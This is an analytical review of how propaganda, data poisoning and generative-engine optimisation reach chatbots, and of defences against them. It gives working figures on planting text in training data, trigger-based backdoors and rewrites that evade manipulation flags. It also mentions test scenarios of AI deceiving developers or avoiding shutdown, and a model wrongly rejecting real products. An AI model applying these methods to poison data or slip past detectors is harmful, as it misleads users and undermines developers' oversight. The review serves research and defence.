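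| NPR | 15 recent false stories | Did not clearly debunk the story | About 25% |
| GDI | Subjects with little coverage | Repeated a contested or false claim | About 70% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things, but a low average and a high rate in data voids can both be correct. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to questions about data voids and in 4% of its other answers. If 5% of questions concern data voids, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.073, or 7.3%. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to how often chatbots repeat propaganda across many questions about Ukraine, while GDI's shows how high the rate can be on obscure ones.

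### Whether the network causes the repetition

None of these rates shows what chatbots would have answered if the Pravda network had never existed. An earlier NewsGuard audit tested ten chatbots on stories spread by John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer who produces Kremlin propaganda in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time, The Kyiv Independent reported. The similarity to the later 33% suggests that NewsGuard's method may measure how readily chatbots accept false stories in general rather than the influence of one network. The similarity isn't proof, because the Pravda sites may have republished some of Dougan's stories.

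Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, though Alyukov and colleagues present them as alternatives, because someone still has to publish the false page that a chatbot finds in a void. They reply that the Pravda network copies stories regardless of Western coverage, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. But a network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at them. Their results are good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects, but don't rule out influence where coverage is thin.

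According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This finding fits both explanations. A propaganda network can add questionable sources even if it has no control over how many reliable ones exist.

To settle whether the network causes false claims through retrieval, researchers would need to ask the same engine the same questions with and without the network's sites in its search results. If the false claims disappeared when the sites were removed, the network would be the cause. If the engine found the same claims on RT or another pro-Kremlin site, the network would be only one of several sources. Neither NewsGuard, nor Alyukov and colleagues, nor Demos made this comparison.

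New evidence could undermine either side's position. Alyukov and colleagues would have to reconsider if Pravda links became common in answers to broad questions that reputable media had covered, or if the network began to concentrate on obscure subjects. So far, the low rates Greene and Shapiro found for ordinary questions support Alyukov and colleagues. Researchers could test DFRLab's prediction by repeating its completion exercise on large open models trained on data from 2025 or later. If several of them could not reproduce the network's articles, the case for widespread absorption would be weaker, though a model can learn a claim without memorising its wording. The strongest test would compare two models whose training data differed only in whether it included the network's text.

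NewsGuard's repetition rate can't settle the dispute, however high or low it is, because it includes false answers regardless of their source. Rerunning Demos's prompts with web search switched off would show how much of the 16.6% came from the models' weights.

### What the cause changes for a user

A chatbot's false claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social misinforms the reader whether it came from a deliberate campaign or a gap in news coverage. The dispute matters more for judging how likely such answers are. The evidence suggests that most users, who ask ordinary questions, will seldom get Kremlin propaganda in reply. The risk is greater for someone who has seen an obscure claim elsewhere and asks a chatbot to explain it.

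Such a user might not do better with a conventional search engine. NPR ran the same questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's debunked the stories most of the time.

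The cause also determines which remedy will work. If an engine retrieves a false claim from a Pravda site, the provider can block the site immediately. But the network mostly copies other pro-Kremlin sources, so the engine may find the same claim on one of those. Publishing a reliable article on the subject would help whichever site the claim is on, because it gives the engine something better to retrieve. Blocking the site won't help if the claim is already in the model's weights.

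## Text written to enter training data

Anyone who wants a lasting influence on chatbots has a reason to target training data as well as search results. A published text has to get through four stages to have that influence:

1. A crawler saves the page, and the software that converts it to plain text keeps the relevant passage.
2. The page survives the programs that developers use to discard duplicates, spam and poor writing.
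3. Training on the text changes the model's answers, even though the model also learns from everything else written on the subject.
4. The change outlasts post-training, in which the developer turns the raw "base" model into a chatbot with example conversations and ratings of answers.

Researchers have mostly tested these stages separately, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, the Pravda network's articles appear in Common Crawl, but this shows only that they passed the first stage.

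### Comments on other people's websites

Computational propaganda is the use of automated accounts to spread a message in bulk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted this way in public comment areas would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(text kept | comment posted) × P(page passes filters | text kept)

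Researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid spamming real websites, they worked on archived copies, replacing existing comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
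| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

The last three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, and removing duplicates made no further difference. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve their survival. A spammer would probably gain more by choosing pages likely to pass the filters than by improving the comments.

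To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment area, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, a number that a spam operation could easily post.

The true number is probably higher. The 3.4% includes pages that require an account, and in a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comment systems had forms open to anyone. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters. Dolma 3 is only one training set, and another developer's filters could be looser or stricter.

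The same analysis ruled out online advertising as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because advertising networks load their content with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. Even with a crawler that runs scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames, which are not part of the page's text. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves.

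Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues imitated this with GPT-4o-mini. Crude attacks that used strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but an ordinary persuasive claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

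Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To detect this, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ))

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high.

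With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, far above the increase of 50 that the researchers counted as success. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

This is a triggered malfunction, not a changed opinion. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. A claim that one office chair is the best has to compete with every other review of office chairs. The threshold of 250 documents therefore can't be assumed to apply to recommendations or political views.

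Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the malfunction survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

The threshold doesn't fit comment spam well either. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 50 for one of Graf and colleagues' comments. The attack that needs only 250 documents also relies on gibberish, which almost never survives rewriting.

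### From a trigger to a preference

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried to change models' preferences. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations where an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison. In 50 comparisons it favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and in 50 factual comparisons it favoured the wrong answer.

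Zhang and colleagues planted text in training data to make models favour one side of a comparison. The attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. After post-training, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted side on questions they had not seen in training. One answered that Texas is smaller than California. A different attack, which made models produce gibberish when given a trigger, was the only one reported to survive with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

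Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on whether the planted text's share of the training data matters or its absolute quantity. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, more than almost any campaign could publish. But the experiment used 100 million tokens of planted text, or about 150,000 articles of 500 words. The Pravda network published that many articles roughly every 15 days in 2024.

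Graf and colleagues planted short texts favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna in training data, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted brand. About 260,000 planted tokens raised that rate by 9.5 percentage points in a base model with 65 million parameters. In a base model 11 times as large, trained on 11 times as much text, about 280,000 planted tokens raised it by 11.1 points. Graf and colleagues don't draw this comparison themselves, but in base models of these sizes the quantity of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data, much as Souly and colleagues found for triggers.

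At the survival rates in the simulation, an attacker would have to post roughly 140,000 comments to get 280,000 tokens into the training data. A campaign that large is possible, but most of the effect disappeared in post-training.

| Model | Stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | Base | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters | After post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
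| 1.3 billion parameters | Base | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest. There were only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, so the remaining two or three points could be due to chance. These figures are for planted text laid out as a conversation with user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily catch. Text without those labels, which looks more like a real comment, left no effect on the largest model.

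The effect persisted less than it did in Zhang and colleagues' study, even though all the planted text in each of Graf and colleagues' models concerned a single pair of brands. The difference may be due to the teams' different post-training data. Neither team tested a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

Developers also update existing models by continuing their pretraining on newer text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) raises the possibility that repeating a plausible falsehood at this stage could overwrite a fact the model learned earlier, much as people come to believe statements they hear often.

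### State media that models have already learned

The best evidence that coordinated text has reached commercial models comes from news written for human readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for long sequences of words that also appeared in those articles.

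Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

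Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, further training on Chinese documents, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to have contributed. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that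 it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This effect survived post-training better than the brand preferences did, possibly because the post-training was in English, while the planted views and the test questions were in Chinese. The model also had little other Chinese text to counter the planted views.

Outside researchers cannot remove state media from a commercial model's training data and compare the results, so Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers in different languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. They also compared 37 countries that are each home to most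 speakers of their main language. Models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in that language if the country had less press freedom.

The language comparisons alone have other possible explanations. For example, people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, whatever the state publishes. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the combined results. Their argument is reasonable, although the size of the influence on commercial models remains unknown.

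They believe the influence has so far been unintentional. It depended on an enormous volume of freely available text with consistent phrasing, and they expect such influence to be strongest in languages that are rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Few companies or campaigners could match a state's output in English, but a campaign in one of these rarer languages would need much less text.

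### An open campaign on Wikipedia

People can reach training data with far less text by editing Wikipedia. It appears in most of the large training sets whose contents are public, and developers often give it extra weight. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. Their additions are factual and follow Wikipedia's editorial policies, so this is lawful advocacy, but it still changes which facts people read and models are trained on.

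In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits on 115 pages. Gnauck is a member of the group, and the other two also work on animal welfare. They used two data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's output.

TrackStar compares texts by their gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers showing how training on it would change each of the model's weights. If a Wikipedia section and a question have similar gradients, training on the section should also help the model predict the question. The researchers paired 36 sections on animal welfare with 36 other sections from the same articles, then ranked all 72 for each question using gradients from Llama 3.1 8B.

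MAGIC estimates what would happen if a document were missing from the training data:

influence of d = loss without d − loss with d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the question, so a document that improves the prediction has a positive influence. MAGIC calculates this influence by working backwards through every step of training, which avoids retraining the model once per document. Brazilek and colleagues gave the finished Llama 3.2 1B model a little further training, called fine-tuning, on 118 of the campaign's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time.

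| Measure | Questions about animal welfare | Other questions about the same organisations and people |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar: campaign's share of the five top-ranked sections | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| MAGIC: campaign's share of the ten most influential documents | 10 of 10 in all five runs | 4 to 6 of 10 |

If the edits had no special connection to the questions, the campaign's share would be about half. The most influential edits tended to contain specific, dated facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position had less influence.

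In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the campaign's passages and another on the random ones. On animal-welfare text, the first model's perplexity was 8.4, 32% lower than the second's 12.4. Perplexity before fine-tuning was 11.9, so training on the campaign's passages lowered it by 29%.

These results are consistent, but they mostly show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare. The comparison passages in the MAGIC and fine-tuning tests were on random subjects. Newspaper reports about cage-free eggs might have helped just as much as the edits, and Brazilek and colleagues propose a comparison of that kind. The TrackStar test used a better comparison, with sections from the same articles, but it measures what training on a section would do and doesn't show that Llama had trained on the edits.

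The researchers nevertheless conclude that the edits have "already shaped how frontier language models handle animal welfare topics". They argue that a frontier model trains on 15 times as much text as a small one, but developers give Wikipedia about three times its normal weight and repeat it about three times. This would dilute the edits by a factor of only 15 / (3 × 3), or about 1.7. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate a factor of two to five.

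This calculation starts from the wrong baseline, because the researchers measured the effect after fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the campaign's. If the 118 passages average 300 tokens and are each counted nine times, they make up about one token in 47 million of a training set of 15 trillion. If quantity matters more than share, as the brand experiments suggest, the edits still amount to fewer than 3,000 tokens per article. That is about a tenth of the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested on a single pair of brands, and that amount raised a base model's preference by only three points.

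Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and press releases about the same events reinforce the Wikipedia edits. But an edit adds less if a model can also learn about a broken promise on eggs from the news. Edits are most likely to matter for organisations about which little else has been written.

The paper's subtitle, *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*, doesn't follow from its results. A model could predict text about animal welfare more accurately without any change in its values, for instance by getting better at predicting both sides of an argument. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what a chatbot says in conversation. A direct test would train one model on the articles as they stood before the edits and another on the edited versions, keep all other data identical, and ask both models the same questions after post-training.

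The campaign may well affect answers sooner through retrieval, but the study didn't test this either.

### Documents about how AI behaves

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closer to measuring values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, and another copy on questions and answers that expressed similar views. They then posed 26 moral problems involving animals and used a language model to judge the answers against criteria such as whether they considered the animals' interests.

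The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the one trained on questions and answers. The first model had also seen about 27 times as much relevant text, so the format may not explain the gap. After 5,000 examples of ordinary chatbot training on other subjects, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents describing AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents praising compassion without mentioning AI. A model answering as an AI assistant may apply descriptions of AI assistants to itself.

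In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the training data contained about AI. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faced a serious choice and behaved well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

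Some scenarios closely matched the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks for which the researchers had written no documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Training data | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
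| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to scenarios they did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others.

The good effect also survived post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time in matching scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to recognise. In some versions, however, adding documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of training left a lasting harmful effect.

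These results come from fairly small models choosing between two written options. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because of the cost, and they did not test whether the models would behave the same way while carrying out real tasks.

Tice and colleagues' finding on persistence conflicts with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents after post-training. The amount of text could also explain it, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

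Even the smaller amount of text that Tice and colleagues found effective, added in the last 1% of training, was 500 million tokens, more than an outside writer could realistically publish. Outsiders also can't choose when their text is used in training. Developers can control both the amount and the timing, so this method is far more useful to them than to a campaigner. Some outsiders have avoided these limits by supplying text directly. A team called Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which Tice and colleagues used in some of their experiments.

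## Detecting and resisting manipulated content

The mildest manipulation is the hardest to detect. If the chair retailer hides a command on its page or invents a safety award, a filter can look for the command and a fact-checker can look for the award. But if the retailer has a language model rewrite a true page to suit generative engines, the result can be accurate, fluent and free of commands. The new page has more statistics, citations and confident statements, but many good pages have these too, so a filter that treats them as warning signs will throw out some of the engine's best evidence.

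Each defence relies on some difference between manipulated and honest text, and fails when that difference is absent.

| Defence | What it assumes about the text | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | It contains a false claim | True but one-sided pages |
| Injection filter | It contains instructions to the model | Open persuasion |
| Perplexity filter | Its wording is unnatural | Fluent prose |
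| Safety classifier | It is harmful or breaks a content policy | Polite falsehoods |
| Comparison with other pages | It stands out from them | Several planted pages that agree |

### Filters made for other threats

Perplexity filters catch machine-optimised strings but little else. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase and colleagues found that such strings made a product description 1.6 to 9 times as hard to predict. Persuasive passages and the most effective rewrites made it easier to predict than the original, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to remove the original description than either of these manipulated versions.

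Safety classifiers also do little to keep false claims out of answers. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested two of them in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. For each of 247 questions, a model rewrote one of five source pages twice, once keeping the facts and once adding a falsehood. Three open models then answered from the pages. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the falsehood and 0.5 if it hedged. The average score was 55.7% without a defence, 54.0% with IBM's Granite Guardian and 52.5% with Meta's Llama Guard 3. These classifiers look for dangerous or abusive content, not factual errors such as a wrong date in a well-written article.

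A third filter had the answering model check its own draft against the retrieved pages. This check can't expose a planted claim, because the planted page supports it. With Llama 4 Scout, it rejected 98.4% of answers even when nobody had tampered with the pages. If the researchers had measured only how it handled attacks, it would have seemed to give almost perfect protection.

Zheng and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian made Llama 4 Scout's answers worse for 74 questions and better for 57. They suggest that the filter removed honest passages that contradicted the falsehood. That may explain some of the changes but not most of them, because the filter removed fewer than 1% of about 2,780 passages. Ordinary variation between runs is a more likely cause.

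The researchers trained their own detector, C-GEO Guard, to distinguish pages with an added falsehood from truthful rewrites and untouched text. It lowered the average score to 29.2% and wrongly blocked about 2% of honest passages. It recognises styles of deception, such as invented studies and fake ratings, but does not check whether claims are true. When the researchers wrote the attacks from a different template, the reduction it achieved on one model fell from 47% to 32%.

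### Looking for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, ask whether a product listing informs the buyer or argues with the model. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. The overall score is

S = max(Σ wⱼsⱼ, b), where b = 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m ≥ 0.65, and 0 otherwise

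Here sⱼ is the score for one device, wⱼ is its weight and m is the highest of the five scores. The system moves a listing to the bottom of the ranking if S reaches 0.55. If the highest score is 0.7, b is 0.53 and the listing passes. If it is 0.8, b is 0.59 and the listing fails. In practice, a single device used forcefully therefore decides the outcome, and the platform can tell the seller which one it was. Two smaller checks test for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

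The researchers tested the system on 1,152 attacks made with CORE, which appends a reasoned argument or a fake review to a listing. It caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. Paraphrasing every listing before ranking also stopped most attacks, but 4.0% of honest items then lost a top-three place. Under SCI-Defense, only 0.6% did.

These results are probably near the best case. The team includes developers of CORE, and a company, TopCited.ai, already uses the system. A single model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the persuasion. Recall was only 50% when the arguments promoted web pages instead of products. The system caught only 2.7% of rewrites that added made-up statistics and 0.8% of texts that claimed a product suited every user. It also flagged only 1.7% of ordinary style improvements, so it rarely flags honest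 sellers who polish their text but gives almost no protection against the mildest manipulation.

Combining filters reduces the effect of manipulation but also flags more original text. Nimase and colleagues set a language-model judge to flag 6% of original descriptions, the same rate as a filter based on a list of promotional words. The judge caught most added statistics but missed most general improvements of the text, while the word list did the reverse. Using both raised the share of originals flagged to 10%. Passages from the best automated search still gained about 0.7 places in a list of ten, down from 1.6.

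### GEO Defender, step by step

GEO Defender, which Li and colleagues presented in September 2026, targets truthful rewrites. It intervenes when the engine chooses pages and again when the model writes the answer.

1. The researchers build 36 training cases from 12 questions and three GEO methods. Each case has an original page, its rewritten version and another relevant page.
2. They train a small add-on to an existing reranker to prefer the original to the rewritten version, and the other relevant page to the rewritten version.
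3. A further term in the training discourages the add-on from favouring one of the two untouched pages over the other.
4. The reranker sends the best five of ten pages to the answering model.
5. Another language model compares successful answers with failures, which either used the rewritten page or rejected good sources. From these it writes a set of rules covering warning signs, signs of an honest page and cases for caution.
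6. The answering model receives the finished rules along with each new question. Its weights don't change.

The second step works on how far the add-on shifts each page's chance of ranking first:

r(d) = ln[π_new(d) / π_old(d)]

L = −E[ln σ(β(r(preferred) − r(rewritten)))]

π_old and π_new are a page's probabilities before and after the add-on, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose the original page's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the rewritten page's falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Their values of r are 0.41 and −1.39, a difference of 1.80. Training lowers the loss, L, by widening this difference.

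Across 616 test cases and five models, the defence reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20%. A perplexity filter reduced it only to 50.03%. The defence also worked against four GEO methods that were not used in training.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of untouched pages, compared with a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
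| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written rules only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The rules alone also made the model rely less on good sources. With the full system, answers used untouched pages 94.12% as much as they did when no rewritten page was present, averaged over all five models, compared with 87.80% without a defence. This measure exceeded 100% on two models.

### Whether to demote a truthful rewrite

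That 94.12% covers only pages that nobody had rewritten. Li and colleagues count every rewritten page as an attack, so their test can't show what happens to a retailer who honestly clarifies a confusing page. They would count blocking that page as correct, whereas *Counter-GEO-Bench* counts it as an error. This difference reflects the wider disagreement over whether truthful rewriting is manipulation.

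An engine has good reason to cancel the advantage of a rewrite that adds no information, because otherwise site owners can rank higher just by hiring an optimiser. But GEO Defender can go further, because it is also trained to rank the rewritten page below another relevant page, regardless of which is more useful to the reader. If an engine did this routinely, site owners would have a reason to leave their pages unclear. Ranking the page where its original version would have ranked is easier to defend, but an engine processing a page for the first time has no original to compare it with.

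A detector would have to recognise optimisation from the finished text, which is hard to separate from recognising AI writing. To test this, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, built GEOFlagBench, a set of 3,200 texts. It contains 2,000 optimised texts and three kinds of control: human-written pages from before October 2022, the same pages polished by AI, and AI-written articles on the same content.

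The best existing detector, which used word frequencies, scored 0.880 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching optimised pages and penalises false alarms. Calling every page optimised would score 0.770. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text that isn't designed to find optimised pages, scored 0.876, which suggests that the detectors were largely picking up AI writing. The share of unoptimised pages that the word-frequency detector wrongly flagged was 56 percentage points higher for AI-written pages than for human-written ones.

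Chu and colleagues then used pairs of texts to train a detector to raise its score after optimisation but keep it the same after ordinary AI polishing. F1 rose to 0.944, and the gap in false positives shrank to 11 points.

The improved detector flagged 8.90% of 10,095 pages from Google results and Gemini's sources. It flagged 16.36% of pages last modified in 2026, up from 7.02% for 2024. These are rough estimates. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pages, false alarms would account for about 500 of the 898 flagged pages. Some of the increase could also come from the spread of AI writing, because the detector still flags AI-written pages more often than others. If the share of AI-written pages had grown by 50 points, that difference alone would raise the flagged share by about five points.

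### One warning in the prompt

A much simpler defence is to warn the model. In *E-GEO*, Bagga and colleagues added a clause to the ranking prompt that told models to mark down manipulative descriptions and list questionable products. They tested 14 manipulative styles, including fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands, on 200 products. The more often the models flagged a style, the further products using it generally fell in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer.

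The researchers also had a program revise four sets of rewriting instructions, three of them manipulative, so that the rewritten text would rank well without being flagged. The average flag rate fell by 60 points, and the average ranking improved by 2.2 places. The program turned instructions to use extreme superlatives into instructions to write sober prose. On GPT-5, the original version of these instructions lowered the ranking by 4.14 places, while the revised version raised it by 0.52.

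Bagga and colleagues conclude that, under the clause, sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulating the model. Their results support only the narrower claim that overt manipulation is penalized. All of these attacks were tested with the clause in place, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the penalty the clause caused. Neutral-sounding content can also mislead. In *SafeGEO*, selective comparisons worded like evidence were among the most effective ways to promote an unsuitable product.

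Warnings help less when the manipulation lies in the evidence. In the tests of GEO Defender, a fixed instruction to scrutinise sources lowered the use of rewritten pages only from 50.32% to 46.98%. On GPT-5.5, it also cut the use of untouched pages from 89.66% to 71.67%. Chen and colleagues' study of search agents' endorsements gave three models a longer warning about injected commands and unreliable sources. The success rate of planted pages fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7.

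### Comparing pages with one another

GRADA, a reranking method from 2025, compares retrieved documents with one another instead of scoring each one alone. Documents that answer the same question usually have much in common, so one that fits the question but differs from the other retrieved documents is suspect. Martinez reports that GRADA cut the success rate of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy.

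Those attacks planted text that differed from the other documents. A truthful rewrite still resembles the other documents, and Li and colleagues place GRADA among the defences that depend on the planted text containing falsehoods, instructions or answers chosen by the attacker. An attacker who controls several pages can also make them support one another.

Measuring similarity between competing listings can make detection worse. An early version of SCI-Defense did this, but most attacks weren't unusually similar to their competitors, so the measure diluted the evidence of persuasion. Removing it raised the share of arguments caught from 81% to 90% and the share of reviews caught from 71% to 96%, at a comparable false-positive rate.

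Chen and colleagues recommend a more demanding comparison, in which the engine checks whether agreeing sources are independent and follows their citations back to the origin. This would address the planted pages that worked best in their tests, which agreed with or cited one another, but they did not build or test such a system. It would also take more work for the engine than for the attacker, because the engine has to check the sources behind every answer, while the attacker can publish a few matching pages once.

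### Who pays for mistakes

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose a shop has a million listings, 1% of them manipulated, and uses SCI-Defense with the accuracy Yu and colleagues measured. It would catch about 9,300 of the 10,000 manipulated listings and wrongly flag about 11,900 of the 990,000 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged listings would be honest. A recorded reason for each demotion and a chance to appeal therefore matter, whatever penalties a platform attaches to spam.

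Martinez warns that a strict filter could penalise small publishers who legitimately promote their own products, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most. For example, if a filter catches 90% of manipulated pages, an operator with 100 of them still has ten in circulation, but an honest shop with one page loses its only page if the filter flags it. A small shop that writes its pages with AI because it can't afford a copywriter may also face a higher risk of being flagged, given the bias that GEOFlagBench exposed.

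These are inferences, because the tests measure false positives by subject, catalogue or authorship, not by the size of the seller. The tests do show that false positive rates can vary widely. When Nimase and colleagues set their judge's threshold to flag 5% of original descriptions in four collections, it flagged 43% of the originals in a fifth collection.

Defences can also wrongly reject whole products, as when Claude dismissed real add-ons for OpenClaw as fake or unsafe. Those mistakes hurt new companies most, because a model has little other information about them.

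Attackers will adapt, but adapting can make their attacks less effective. When Yu and colleagues shortened CORE's texts to the length of an honest description, the share of targets in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. SCI-Defense at its normal setting then stopped few of those that remained. The revised attacks in *E-GEO* escaped the warning by becoming milder, and gained less than a place on GPT-5. A defence may therefore do more to limit the effects of manipulation than to eliminate it. None of these tests establishes how well a defence would work against attackers who had studied it for months.

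### Defences for training data

Developers can filter training data by source or quality, and keep provenance records of where and when they collected each document. Most of the evidence on these measures is indirect, coming from studies of how text enters training data rather than from trials of defences.

The pattern resembles the one in retrieval. In Graf and colleagues' simulation of comment spam, the filters evaluated the page around a comment, not the motive behind it. Rewriting with a language model removed gibberish but left most ordinary persuasion.

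Blocking known sources misses copies of their text on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the text that matched Chinese state media. Matching the text itself would find more of these copies but would miss paraphrases.

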